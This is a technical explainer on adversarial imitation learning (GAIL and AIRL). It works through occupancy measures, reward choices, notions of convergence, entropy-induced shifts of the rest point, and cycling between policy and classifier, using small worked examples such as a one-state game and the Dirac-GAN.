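# Convergence and cycling in adversarial reward learning

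## How a classifier and a policy train each other

Adversarial reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act like an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour, without anyone specifying the behaviour's goal. It trains two models at once. A classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner's policy, its rule for choosing actions, changes to earn more reward, which is calculated from the classifier's output. The classifier then trains on the learner's new behaviour, which changes the reward, and the process repeats.

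Ideally, the loop ends with a policy that behaves like the expert and a classifier that can no longer tell their behavior apart. In practice, training can oscillate, as Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) point out in *C-GAIL*, and the reward can stop carrying useful information.

### Imitation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error on a numerical reward, which someone has to supply. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of how hard this can be. A good driver balances speed against safety and comfort, and few people could write a formula for that balance. Recording a good driver is much easier, and imitation learning starts from such recordings. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by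 observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert.

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats the recordings as labelled examples and trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state. But a small error can take the learner into a state the expert never visited, where the model has no examples to follow and errs again. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that over T steps, a matching error of size ε can lower performance by an amount on the order of εT² if the learner trains only on the expert's recorded states. If the learner instead runs its own policy and compares the results with the expert's, as adversarial methods do, the drop is at most on the order of εT.

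### States, actions and the occupancy measure

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward r(s,a) attaches a number to each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as one now. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s, and its value under the reward r is the expected discounted total:

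V(π, r) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In imitation learning everything here is in place except r.

Take a car that is either in its lane or in the ditch. In the lane it can go straight, which keeps it there, or swerve, which puts it in the ditch for good. It starts in the lane, and γ is 0.9. The expert is good but not perfect and swerves with probability 0.01; the learner swerves with probability 0.1. (Swamy and colleagues use a problem of this type, under the name CLIFF, in their proofs.)

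The two policies differ by nine percentage points in a single probability. To see what that does to the drive as a whole, one needs the occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The learner is still in its lane at step t with probability 0.9ᵗ, so its occupancy of the lane is the sum of (0.9 × 0.9)ᵗ, or 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. The total over all pairs is always 1/(1 − γ), here 10, which leaves 4.74 for the ditch. The same sum for the expert gives 9.17 in the lane and 0.83 in the ditch. So the learner spends 47% of its discounted time in the ditch and the expert 8%. (Some authors multiply by 1 − γ to make the occupancy measure a probability distribution. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, do so and call the result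 the state-action visitation distribution.)

The occupancy measure is useful for two reasons. First, the value of a policy is linear in it, since V(π, r) is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs. Second, it determines the policy in every state the policy visits, because dividing ρ_π(s,a) by the total for state s gives π(a|s). For example, the learner's probability of going straight is 4.74/5.26 = 0.9. A perfect driver never enters the ditch, so its occupancy measure doesn't determine what it would do there. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore has the expert's policy in every state the expert visits, and it earns the expert's value under any reward.

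### The adversarial idea

The technique for matching the two distributions comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator that turns random noise into samples with a discriminator D(x) that estimates the probability that x came from the real data. The discriminator is trained to maximise, and the generator to minimise, the expected log D(x) on real data plus the expected log(1 − D(x)) on generated samples. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)), the real data's share of the density at x. Substituting this into the objective gives, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are equal and D is one half everywhere. Training the discriminator to its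 optimum before every generator step takes too much computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternate k discriminator steps with one generator step, and used k = 1 in their experiments. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that this is a game and not an ordinary optimisation problem because each player's loss depends on the other's parameters, which it cannot change.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, put the expert's occupancy measure in the place of the real data and the learner's in the place of the generated samples. Their method, GAIL, became the model for a large family of imitation algorithms. From here on D(s,a) is the classifier's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. GAIL's own formulas use D for the learner's probability, so D and 1 − D trade places in what follows. The payoff, which the classifier raises and the policy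 lowers, is

E_E[ log D(s,a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s,a)) ] − τ H(π)

E_E and E_π are discounted sums along the expert's and the learner's runs. H(π) is the policy's entropy, the discounted expectation of −log π(a|s), and τ sets how much the policy gains from choosing at random.

### One round of GAIL

At the start of each round, the current policy acts in the environment and the algorithm stores the resulting state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon collected 5,000 pairs per round on small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and 50,000 on simulated robots, and ran between 200 and 1,500 rounds. The expert's recordings stay the same in every round.

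Next comes the classifier. It takes a gradient step that increases log D on the expert's pairs and log(1 − D) on the fresh ones, which is ordinary training of a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss. If it trained to the end, it would reach

D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

GAIL takes only one step per round, so D is usually somewhere on the way there, and the target moves with the policy.

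The algorithm then turns D into a reward. A GAN can skip this step because the discriminator's gradient passes through the generated image into the generator. In GAIL, the policy's parameters affect the pairs that the classifier scores through the environment, and the algorithm has no formula for the environment to differentiate. So it gives each pair the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is high when the classifier classifies the pair as the expert's.

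Last, the policy takes a reinforcement learning step on this reward. The update follows the gradient

E_π[ ∇ log π(a|s) Q(s,a) ]

where Q(s,a) is the discounted reward that the learner can expect from taking a in s and then following its policy. An action becomes more likely if it leads to expert-like states later on, even if it scores poorly at once. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy may move in one step, because their gradient estimates were noisy. They set τ to zero on every task but one.

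GAIL can learn from very little demonstration data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ho and Ermon gave each algorithm four demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. Behavioural cloning scored 51, GAIL 3,614 and the expert 3,571. On Reacher, an arm-reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needs a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

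### Three rewards from one classifier

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways to turn D into a reward, including the three relevant here. With the classifier at its best response, these three give the following rewards for the car (natural logarithms).

| Pair | ρ_E | ρ_π | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
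| lane, straight | 9.08 | 4.74 | 0.66 | 1.07 | −0.42 | 0.65 |
| lane, swerve | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.16 | −1.91 | −1.75 |
| ditch | 0.83 | 4.74 | 0.15 | 0.16 | −1.91 | −1.75 |

All three rewards rank the pairs in the same order, since each rises with D, but they differ in sign and steepness. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so in a task where an episode can end early, the learner gains by keeping it going, whether or not it resembles the expert. The reward log D is always negative, so the learner gains by ending the episode quickly. In five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues studied, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to go with better behaviour. On those tasks −log(1 − D) had a large advantage, mostly because of its bias toward longer episodes. The advantage disappeared once they added an explicit absorbing state, which an episode enters when it ends. With that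 correction, log D − log(1 − D) did best on demonstrations from trained agents, while −log(1 − D) did best on human ones.

Only the reward −log(1 − D) makes the policy lower exactly the quantity that the classifier raises. The reward log D corresponds to a change that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for GANs. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, so log(1 − D) flattens and the generator gets almost no gradient. Maximising log D instead gives a much stronger gradient and keeps the same fixed point. Descriptions of GAIL's reward sometimes differ. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives it as log D, whereas GAIL's published formula converts to −log(1 − D).

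The remaining reward, log D − log(1 − D), is the classifier's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. When the classifier is the best response to the policy, this reward equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), the log of how many times more often the expert visits the pair than the policy does. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that a policy maximising this reward minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its own occupancy measure to the expert's. This divergence heavily penalises the policy for visiting pairs the expert rarely visits.

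This is the reward of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed to get a reusable reward out of the loop as well as a policy. GAIL's classifier cannot provide one, because at the ideal end of training it outputs one half for every pair. AIRL runs the same loop but gives the classifier a special form:

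D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) )

Here f is a learned function, and π(a|s) comes directly from the current policy. Substituting this into log D − log(1 − D) leaves f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus of weight one. When D reaches one half, f equals log π_E(a|s), so it still contains information about the expert. Fu and colleagues split f into a part that depends only on the state, which they keep as the reward, and a correction for the value of the next state. In one test they trained on a four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy GAIL had learned on the intact robot and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still presents AIRL with the same loop and reward formula.

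### The general form

Guan and colleagues write the whole family as a single problem: minimise over policies, and maximise over rewards, the quantity

V(π_E, r) − V(π, r) − ψ(r)

The maximisation searches for the reward under which the expert most outperforms the learner, and the minimisation searches for the policy that makes this gap smallest. The regulariser ψ penalises the reward r. Without a penalty or a limit on r, any difference between the two occupancy measures would let the gap grow without bound.

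The payoff is linear in r when ψ is zero for every reward in some allowed set and infinite outside it, because the payoff within the set is then just V(π_E, r) − V(π, r). Abbeel and Ng's method has this form, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features and a limit on the size of the weights. So does the method in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007). If the allowed set contains no reward that explains the expert's behaviour, the learner can close the gap in value completely and still act nothing like the expert. Ho and Ermon ran two algorithms with linear rewards of this kind on the simulated four-legged robot, and both did worse than choosing actions at random.

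The logistic payoff fits the form too, though it takes a line of algebra to see it. Write r = −log(1 − D), so that r is positive and D = 1 − exp(−r). Leaving the entropy bonus aside, GAIL's payoff becomes

E_E[ log(1 − exp(−r)) ] − E_π[ r ]

Adding and subtracting E_E[r] turns this into V(π_E, r) − V(π, r) − ψ(r), with

ψ(r) = E_E[ r − log(1 − exp(−r)) ]

for positive r, and ψ infinite otherwise. This is the regulariser that Ho and Ermon introduced, with their costs rewritten as rewards. It grows without limit as the reward on the expert's pairs approaches zero. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that other choices of ψ produce other divergences in the same way.

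In the car example, suppose the linear payoff allows any reward between −1 and 1. The maximising reward is then 1 for going straight in the lane and −1 for everything else, and the payoff is 8.69, the total difference between the occupancy measures. If the learner improved until it swerved with probability 0.011, slightly worse than the expert, the maximising reward would still be the same. The logistic payoff, by contrast, is curved in the reward, so its maximum lies at a moderate value that depends on the ratio of the two occupancies, and the rewards of different state-action pairs move closer together as the learner approaches the expert.

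### A one-state game

Even the car is too complicated for following both players by hand. The running example for the rest of the analysis has one state, two actions and a single decision. The expert picks action 1 with probability p. The learner picks it with probability

q = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ))

where θ is the policy's only parameter and can be any real number. The classifier has one score per action, w1 and w2, and its probability that action i came from the expert is D(i) = sigmoid(w_i). The difference between the scores is u = w1 − w2.

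If the scores themselves serve as the reward, the linear payoff is

p w1 + (1 − p) w2 − q w1 − (1 − q) w2 = (p − q) u

The two scores enter only through u, and the game has shrunk to one number per player. The logistic payoff keeps both scores:

p log D(1) + (1 − p) log D(2) + q log(1 − D(1)) + (1 − q) log(1 − D(2))

Under AIRL, the reward for action i is w_i, because log D − log(1 − D) inverts the sigmoid. The policy's expected reward is then w2 + q u, so again only u affects which action it should prefer. The policy therefore faces the same problem under the linear payoff as under a logistic classifier with AIRL's reward, and any difference between the two games comes from the classifier.

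Luo and colleagues make a similar reduction, which they call one-step GAIL. They cut the learner's run to a single step, so the values of D and π for each state-action pair evolve independently of those for other pairs. As in the one-state game, actions no longer affect later states.

Suppose p = 0.7 and the learner starts at θ = 0, so q = 0.5. The best logistic classifier has D(1) = 0.7/1.2 = 0.58 and D(2) = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The scores are w1 = 0.34 and w2 = −0.51, so u = 0.85, which favours action 1, the action the learner chooses too rarely. In general the best response is u = log(p/(1 − p)) − θ, the gap between the expert's log-odds and the learner's. When q = p, this gap and both scores are zero, and D is one half for both actions. Luo and colleagues call this the desired state.

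## What it means for the training to converge

In the desired state, the policy equals the expert's and the classifier outputs one half everywhere. A paper that reports convergence may mean that training gets there, but it may also mean something weaker, or something different. The claim could be any of these:

- The parameters stop moving.
- The players reach a rest point, where neither player's gradient moves it.
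- They reach a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing alone.
- The worst-case imitation gap is small: under every reward in some allowed set, the policy earns nearly as much as the expert.
- The policy equals the expert's.
- The learned reward equals the reward behind the expert's behaviour.

A run can pass several of these tests and still end with the wrong policy. Even when the policy is right, the run may not identify the reward.

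### Stopping, resting and arriving

Parameters can stop moving because the learning rate shrinks toward zero. If each step is half the size of the one before, the total distance the parameters can travel is limited, so they settle even if they have not reached an equilibrium. Parameters can also keep changing while the policy stays the same, since different parameter values can give a neural network the same function.

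A rest point is a more meaningful place to stop, but its existence doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Luo and colleagues use two standard definitions from control theory. A rest point is Lyapunov stable if a run that starts close enough to it stays close. It is asymptotically stable if such a run also converges to it. If nearby runs circle a rest point at a constant distance, the point is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

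*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) repeats a common claim that ignores this difference. The claim is that if the classifier reaches its optimum in every round, the loop converges to a fixed point where the learner's occupancy measure matches the expert's. As written, the policy step in each round picks the policy with the highest expected reward. In the one-state game with p = 0.9, if the learner always picks action 1, the best classifier has D(1) = 0.47 and D(2) = 1, so the learner switches to always picking action 2. The best classifier then has D(1) = 1 and D(2) = 0.09, and the learner switches back. The matching policy and its best classifier are a fixed point, because all policies tie when D is one half, but this loop never reaches it.

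### Saddle points and leader-follower solutions

Write the payoff as f(x, y), where x stands for the policy, which lowers it, and y for the classifier, which raises it. At a saddle point (x\*, y\*),

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for all x and y

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it suits games in which both players choose at the same time. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) argues that GANs are instead games in which one player leads and the other follows. The generator is chosen first, and the discriminator responds to it. The same order fits GAIL, with the policy as the leader.

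A leader has to take the reply into account. Its best choice minimises

φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y)

A global minimax point is a pair in which x\* minimises φ and y\* is a best reply to x\*. Such a point always exists if f is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets, but a saddle point may not. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y). For any x, some y makes the payoff 1, and for any y, some x makes it −1. The player who moves second can therefore always get their best payoff, so there is no pair in which both players are making best replies.

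Gradient training only explores the neighbourhood of the current parameters, so both ideas have local versions. A local saddle point satisfies the saddle inequalities for all x and y close to it. For a local minimax point, the follower may reply, but only nearby. Formally, there must be a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to zero as δ does, such that for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of the point,

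f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y\* of f(x, y′)

Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, but the converse fails, and gradient training can end at a point where it fails. An example comes from Daskalakis and Panageas, in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*:

f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy

If y stays at 0, moving x away from 0 in either direction lowers the payoff, so the origin isn't a saddle point. But the best reply to x is y = 0.6x, which turns the payoff into 0.055x². A leader that accounts for this reply keeps x at 0, so the origin is a local minimax point. Daskalakis and Panageas show that simultaneous gradient steps converge there if they are small enough. (Their term "local min-max" means a local saddle point, not a local minimax point as Jin and colleagues define it.) So a run can converge to a policy and classifier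 from which the policy could still gain if the classifier were held fixed.

Global minimax points need not be rest points. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, where (0, π) is a global minimax point even though the gradient in x there is 0.2π. If x moved down that gradient, the follower could raise the payoff above its original value by making y jump to near −π. Gradient training makes no such jumps, so it wouldn't stay at (0, π).

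When the policy is described by its occupancy measure, GAIL's objective is convex in the policy and concave in the classifier, so the order of play doesn't change the value of the game. Ho and Ermon rely on this in their proofs. The objective is no longer convex-concave when it is written in terms of neural network parameters.

Even when the order of play does not change the game's value, it can change the solutions. In the one-state game with linear payoff (p − q)u, where p = 0.9 and u is between −1 and 1, the only saddle point is q = 0.9 and u = 0. If the policy leads, it chooses q = 0.9, which makes the payoff zero for every u, so every u is a best reply. The pair q = 0.9, u = 1 therefore counts as a global minimax point, although the reward u = 1 would immediately push q higher. If the classifier leads, it has to choose u = 0, and then every q is a best reply, including q = 0.2.

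Swamy and colleagues deal with this ambiguity in algorithms that compute a best-response policy for each new reward. They note that, without regularisation, these policies typically jump around as the reward changes instead of approaching a single policy. They add an entropy bonus, which makes the best response unique.

### A small imitation gap

Swamy and colleagues define the imitation gap as the expert's expected return minus the learner's, under the true reward. That reward is unknown, so they bound the gap by its largest value over a set of rewards that contains the true one.

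An approximate saddle point is enough to bound the gap between the learner and the expert. Suppose the payoff is linear and averaged over T time steps, and neither player can gain more than ε/2 by changing alone. The learner could bring the payoff to zero against any classifier by switching to the expert's policy. Since that switch gains at most ε/2, the current payoff is at most ε/2. The classifier can raise it by at most another ε/2, so the per-step gap is at most ε under any allowed reward. The total gap over all T steps therefore grows at most in proportion to εT.

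The argument doesn't work for a local saddle point, because it compares the learner's policy with the expert's, which may be far from it. It also bounds the gap only for the policy in the approximate saddle point, which in many guarantees is the average iterate, the mixture of all policies produced during training.

The gap can vanish while the behaviour still differs if the set of rewards is too narrow. If the rewards depend only on whether the car is in its lane, a learner that stays in the lane while constantly sounding the horn has no gap.

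A nearly correct policy can still have a large gap, because small errors add up over a long drive. With a perfect expert and a discount factor of 0.999, a learner that swerves with probability 0.001 at each step spends half of its discounted time in the ditch.

### The right policy with an unknown reward

If GAIL converges as intended, the classifier outputs one half for every state-action pair. Every pair then gets the same reward, 0.69, so a new policy trained on that reward would learn nothing.

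An output of one half doesn't prove that the policy is good, either. In a one-state problem, a classifier that must give both actions the same score does best by outputting one half for both, whatever q is. The policy then gets the same reward for either action, so it doesn't change. Without an entropy bonus, every value of q, including 0.2, is part of a saddle point of this restricted game.

Other methods do aim to recover a reward, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure their success separately for the policy and the reward. For the policy they use the divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories, and for the reward the error in its parameters. The two need separate treatment because many rewards lead to the same policy. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis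 of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe all of them for an expert that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of weight τ. They are the functions

r(s,a) = τ log π_E(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[ f(s′) | s, a ]

where f can be any function of the state (apart from a mild condition on its size). For a given f, the best achievable value from state s turns out to be f(s) itself.

The car example shows how different these rewards can be. Let τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, let the expert swerve with probability 0.01, and suppose the ditch has only one action. Setting f to zero everywhere gives one compatible reward, and changing f to −5.1 in the ditch gives another.

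| Pair | f(ditch) = 0 | f(ditch) = −5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| lane, straight | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| lane, swerve | −4.61 | −0.02 |
| ditch | 0 | −0.51 |

The reward in the middle column penalizes swerving heavily and being in the ditch not at all. The reward in the right column barely penalizes swerving but penalizes every step in the ditch. Both make it optimal to swerve exactly 1% of the time, so it is impossible to distinguish them from any number of demonstrations on this road.

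If a guard rail is added that keeps a swerving car in its lane, a learner with the middle reward still swerves 1% of the time, but one with the reward on the right swerves about half the time. Watching the expert on the new road would therefore show which reward is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With entropy regularisation, demonstrations under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant.

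### Why an entropy bonus moves GAIL off the desired state

Luo and colleagues ask whether the desired state is a rest point of GAIL, and their answer is no if the policy receives an entropy bonus. They treat training time as continuous and let the players change D(s,a) and π(a|s) directly, which removes the neural networks from the analysis. With D as the expert's probability, their equations are

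dD(s,a)/dt = ρ_E(s,a)/D(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)/(1 − D(s,a))

dπ(a|s)/dt = ρ_π(s) A(s,a)

Here ρ_π(s) is the policy's total occupancy of state s. The advantage A(s,a) is the extra reward the learner can expect from starting with action a instead of drawing its first action from the policy. The reward at each step includes the bonus, so it is −log(1 − D(s,a)) − τ log π(a|s).

At the desired state, the classifier's equation gives 2ρ_E − 2ρ_E = 0, so the classifier stays where it is. The policy's reward from the classifier is log 2 at every step regardless of what the learner does, so it drops out of the advantage. Only the entropy bonus is left. Write h(s) for the entropy of the expert's choice of action in state s. Luo and colleagues arrive at

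A(s,a) = τ Σₙ γⁿ ( E[h(sₙ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a] − E[h(sₙ) | s₀ = s] )

Different actions generally lead to states that differ in how random the expert's choices are, so the advantage is nonzero for some actions and the policy moves. When τ = 0, however, the expression is zero and the desired state is a rest point.

The proof has a slip in how it handles the first action. The advantage fixes that action to be a, so its bonus should be −τ log π_E(a|s), which depends on a. The proof averages this bonus over all actions and gets τh(s), which then cancels. The correct advantage has an additional term,

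τ ( −log π_E(a|s) − h(s) )

The conclusion still holds, and more widely than the published proof shows. The one-state game has no later states, so the published formula gives an advantage of zero and would make the desired state a rest point. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the missing term is −0.022 for action 1 and 0.198 for action 2, so the policy starts shifting towards action 2. With the term included, the desired state is a rest point only if the expert acts like a learner rewarded only for entropy, which in the one-state game means p = ½.

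The one-step equations of Luo and colleagues have a related problem, because they treat each action's probability separately. Under these equations, even at τ = 0, every action's probability grows at the same rate in the desired state, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one. Enforcing that constraint removes the common growth and makes the equations consistent with the corollary.

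The theorem shows that the rest point has moved, but not that training cycles. A policy that leaves the desired state may go straight to a nearby point and stay there, so the theorem alone can't explain the oscillating training curves that motivated the paper. Of the tasks in the original GAIL experiments, the theorem applies only to Reacher, where Ho and Ermon set τ to 0.001. Luo and colleagues still regard the entropy bonus as essential because it encourages exploration and prevents overfitting.

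### How far the bonus moves the policy

The one-state game is simple enough to find the new rest point. Under the logistic payoff, the best classifier has D(1) = p/(p + q) and D(2) = (1 − p)/(2 − p − q). The policy is at rest when the extra reward for action 1 balances the entropy it would lose by choosing that action more often:

log(1 − D(2)) − log(1 − D(1)) = τ log( q/(1 − q) )

Substituting the best classifier gives

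(1 + τ) log( q/(1 − q) ) = log( (p + q)/(2 − p − q) )

For τ = 0, the solution is q = p. For p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, it is q = 0.859, with D(1) = 0.51 and D(2) = 0.41. This is a saddle point, since neither player can gain by changing alone. Training that converges to it still ends with a policy that chooses action 2 about 14% of the time, whereas the expert does so 10% of the time. For small τ, the shift away from p is approximately 2p(1 − p) τ log(p/(1 − p)), so it shrinks in proportion to the bonus.

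With the linear payoff and the same bonus, the players' objective is

(p − q)u − τ H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the learner's choice. The classifier is at rest only if q = p. The policy is at rest if u = τ log(q/(1 − q)), so the rest point is

q = p, u = τ log( p/(1 − p) )

For p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the policy matches the expert exactly and u is 0.22. The table compares the two payoffs for other values of τ.

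| τ | q, logistic payoff | q, linear payoff | u, linear payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8996 | 0.9 | 0.0022 |
| 0.01 | 0.896 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.859 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.9 | 2.20 |

The shift in this game is very large at τ = 1, but it would be negligible at the setting Ho and Ermon used on Reacher.

The two payoffs differ because a policy with an entropy bonus drifts towards choosing at random unless a reward holds it at q = 0.9. Under the linear payoff, the classifier can keep supplying that reward after the policies match, because the payoff is then the same for every u. The logistic classifier gets a lower payoff if its outputs differ from one half when the policies match, so it supplies a reward only while some mismatch remains. The game settles where the mismatch is just large enough for the reward to offset the bonus.

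Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour establish the linear result for general problems with many steps. With unlimited demonstrations, they show, the linear game with an entropy bonus is equivalent to fitting the policy by maximum likelihood. The one-state version takes only a line. For a given u, the best policy is q = sigmoid(u/τ), and substituting it into the objective leaves, with the sign reversed,

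τ ( −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) )

The classifier minimises this quantity over u. The quantity is τ times the cross-entropy loss for predicting the expert's action, and its minimum is at q = p.

The policy can match the expert exactly only if the range of rewards is large enough. If u can't exceed 0.1 in the example with τ = 0.1, the classifier's best choice is u = 0.1, and the policy ends at sigmoid(1) = 0.73, which is further from the expert than where it ends with the logistic payoff.

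Even when the match is exact, the size of the learned reward depends on τ. In the table, u varies a thousandfold for the same expert. If the expert also trades off reward against entropy, u equals the expert's true reward difference only when the learner and the expert have the same τ.

The linear payoff with unrestricted scores corresponds to a constant regulariser ψ. Ho and Ermon prove that with a constant ψ, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, even with the entropy bonus. In their proof, the rewards act as Lagrange multipliers that enforce this equality, one for each state-action pair. GAIL's regulariser replaces the constraint with a penalty, so GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus τ times the entropy. The divergence is flat at its minimum, but the entropy usually isn't flat there, in which case any positive τ moves the solution at least slightly away from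 the expert's occupancy measure.

They gave up exact matching for practical reasons. A real set of demonstrations covers only a tiny part of a large environment, and a learner that matched it exactly could never visit a state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. Exact matching would also impose a separate constraint for every pair, which is unworkable when the policy is a neural network and the environment is large.

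## Why the two players can circle each other

Suppose a run starts close to the desired state. The classifier detects the remaining mismatch and changes the reward, the policy adapts to the new reward, and the classifier has to change it again. These corrections may shrink until both players are at rest, or they may carry the players around the rest point at a constant distance. In most cases, the second derivatives of the payoff at the rest point are enough to determine which happens.

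### The joint gradient field

Write the payoff as f(x, y) again, with x for the policy's parameters and y for the classifier's. The policy moves down its gradient and the classifier moves up its own, so at each point the two together move in the direction

v(x, y) = ( −∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y )

With a very small learning rate, a run follows these arrows along a smooth curve. Close to a rest point the arrows are approximately linear in the displacement from it. The matrix of that linear map is the Jacobian of v, which has four blocks of second derivatives (a semicolon separates the rows):

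J = [ −f_xx, −f_xy ; f_yx, f_yy ]

The diagonal blocks of the Jacobian describe how each player's gradient changes with its own parameters, and the off-diagonal blocks describe how it changes with the other player's. The two off-diagonal blocks contain the same numbers with opposite signs, because one player minimizes the function that the other maximizes. When f = xy, the diagonal blocks are zero. The arrow at (x, y) is then (−y, x), which is at right angles to the displacement from the origin, so the players circle the origin and never get closer to it. Gradient descent on a single loss can't circle like this, because its Jacobian is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues.

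If J has an eigenvalue a + bi, a displacement in the corresponding direction rotates at b radians per unit of time while its size changes like exp(at), so a negative a damps the motion. Nearby runs converge to the rest point if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and almost all of them leave if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. For a system with only two parameters, *C-GAIL* uses the fact that a negative trace and a positive determinant guarantee that both real parts are negative.

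*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) lists the case where the eigenvalues have zero real parts as marginally stable, meaning that nearby runs stay close (provided any repeated eigenvalues have a full set of independent eigenvectors). That is true of linear systems, but not in general. For example, dx/dt = x³ has the eigenvalue zero at the origin, and every run that starts elsewhere moves away. When the real parts are zero, stability depends on higher derivatives.

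Real training takes steps of a finite size h. One step multiplies a small displacement by 1 + hλ, where λ is the eigenvalue, and this factor has to be smaller than 1 in size. That requires

h < 2|a| / (a² + b²)

Fast rotation with little damping requires a low learning rate. *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (Nie and Patel, 2018) shows that even at the best learning rate, the number of steps needed grows with the square of b/a, the ratio of rotation to damping. A system that is stable in theory can therefore keep circling for longer than is practical to train it.

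### A GAN with two parameters

The cleanest example of circling is the Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) introduced in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*. The real data are always the number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the classifier gives each x the score wx, so each player has one parameter. In this report's convention, where a high score means real data, the payoff is

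ℓ(0) + ℓ(−wθ)

Here ℓ(t) is log sigmoid(t) for the logistic payoff and just t for the linear one. The players move according to

dθ/dt = w ℓ′(−wθ)

dw/dt = −θ ℓ′(−wθ)

If we multiply the first equation by θ and the second by w, then add them, the right-hand sides cancel. So θ² + w² never changes, and every run goes around a circle. The eigenvalues at the rest point θ = w = 0 are ±ℓ′(0)i, which are ±0.5i for the logistic payoff and ±i for the linear one.

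Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 with a flat classifier, w = 0. The classifier learns to score smaller numbers as more real, so w becomes negative and the generator moves left. As long as θ is above 0, w keeps falling, so the classifier's slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, and the generator overshoots. The slope then starts to flatten and reaches zero when the generator is at −1, where the same process begins in the other direction. Even a generator that starts exactly at 0 won't stay there if the slope isn't zero. Training the classifier at that point doesn't flatten the slope, because the slope doesn't affect the score at x = 0, where all the data are.

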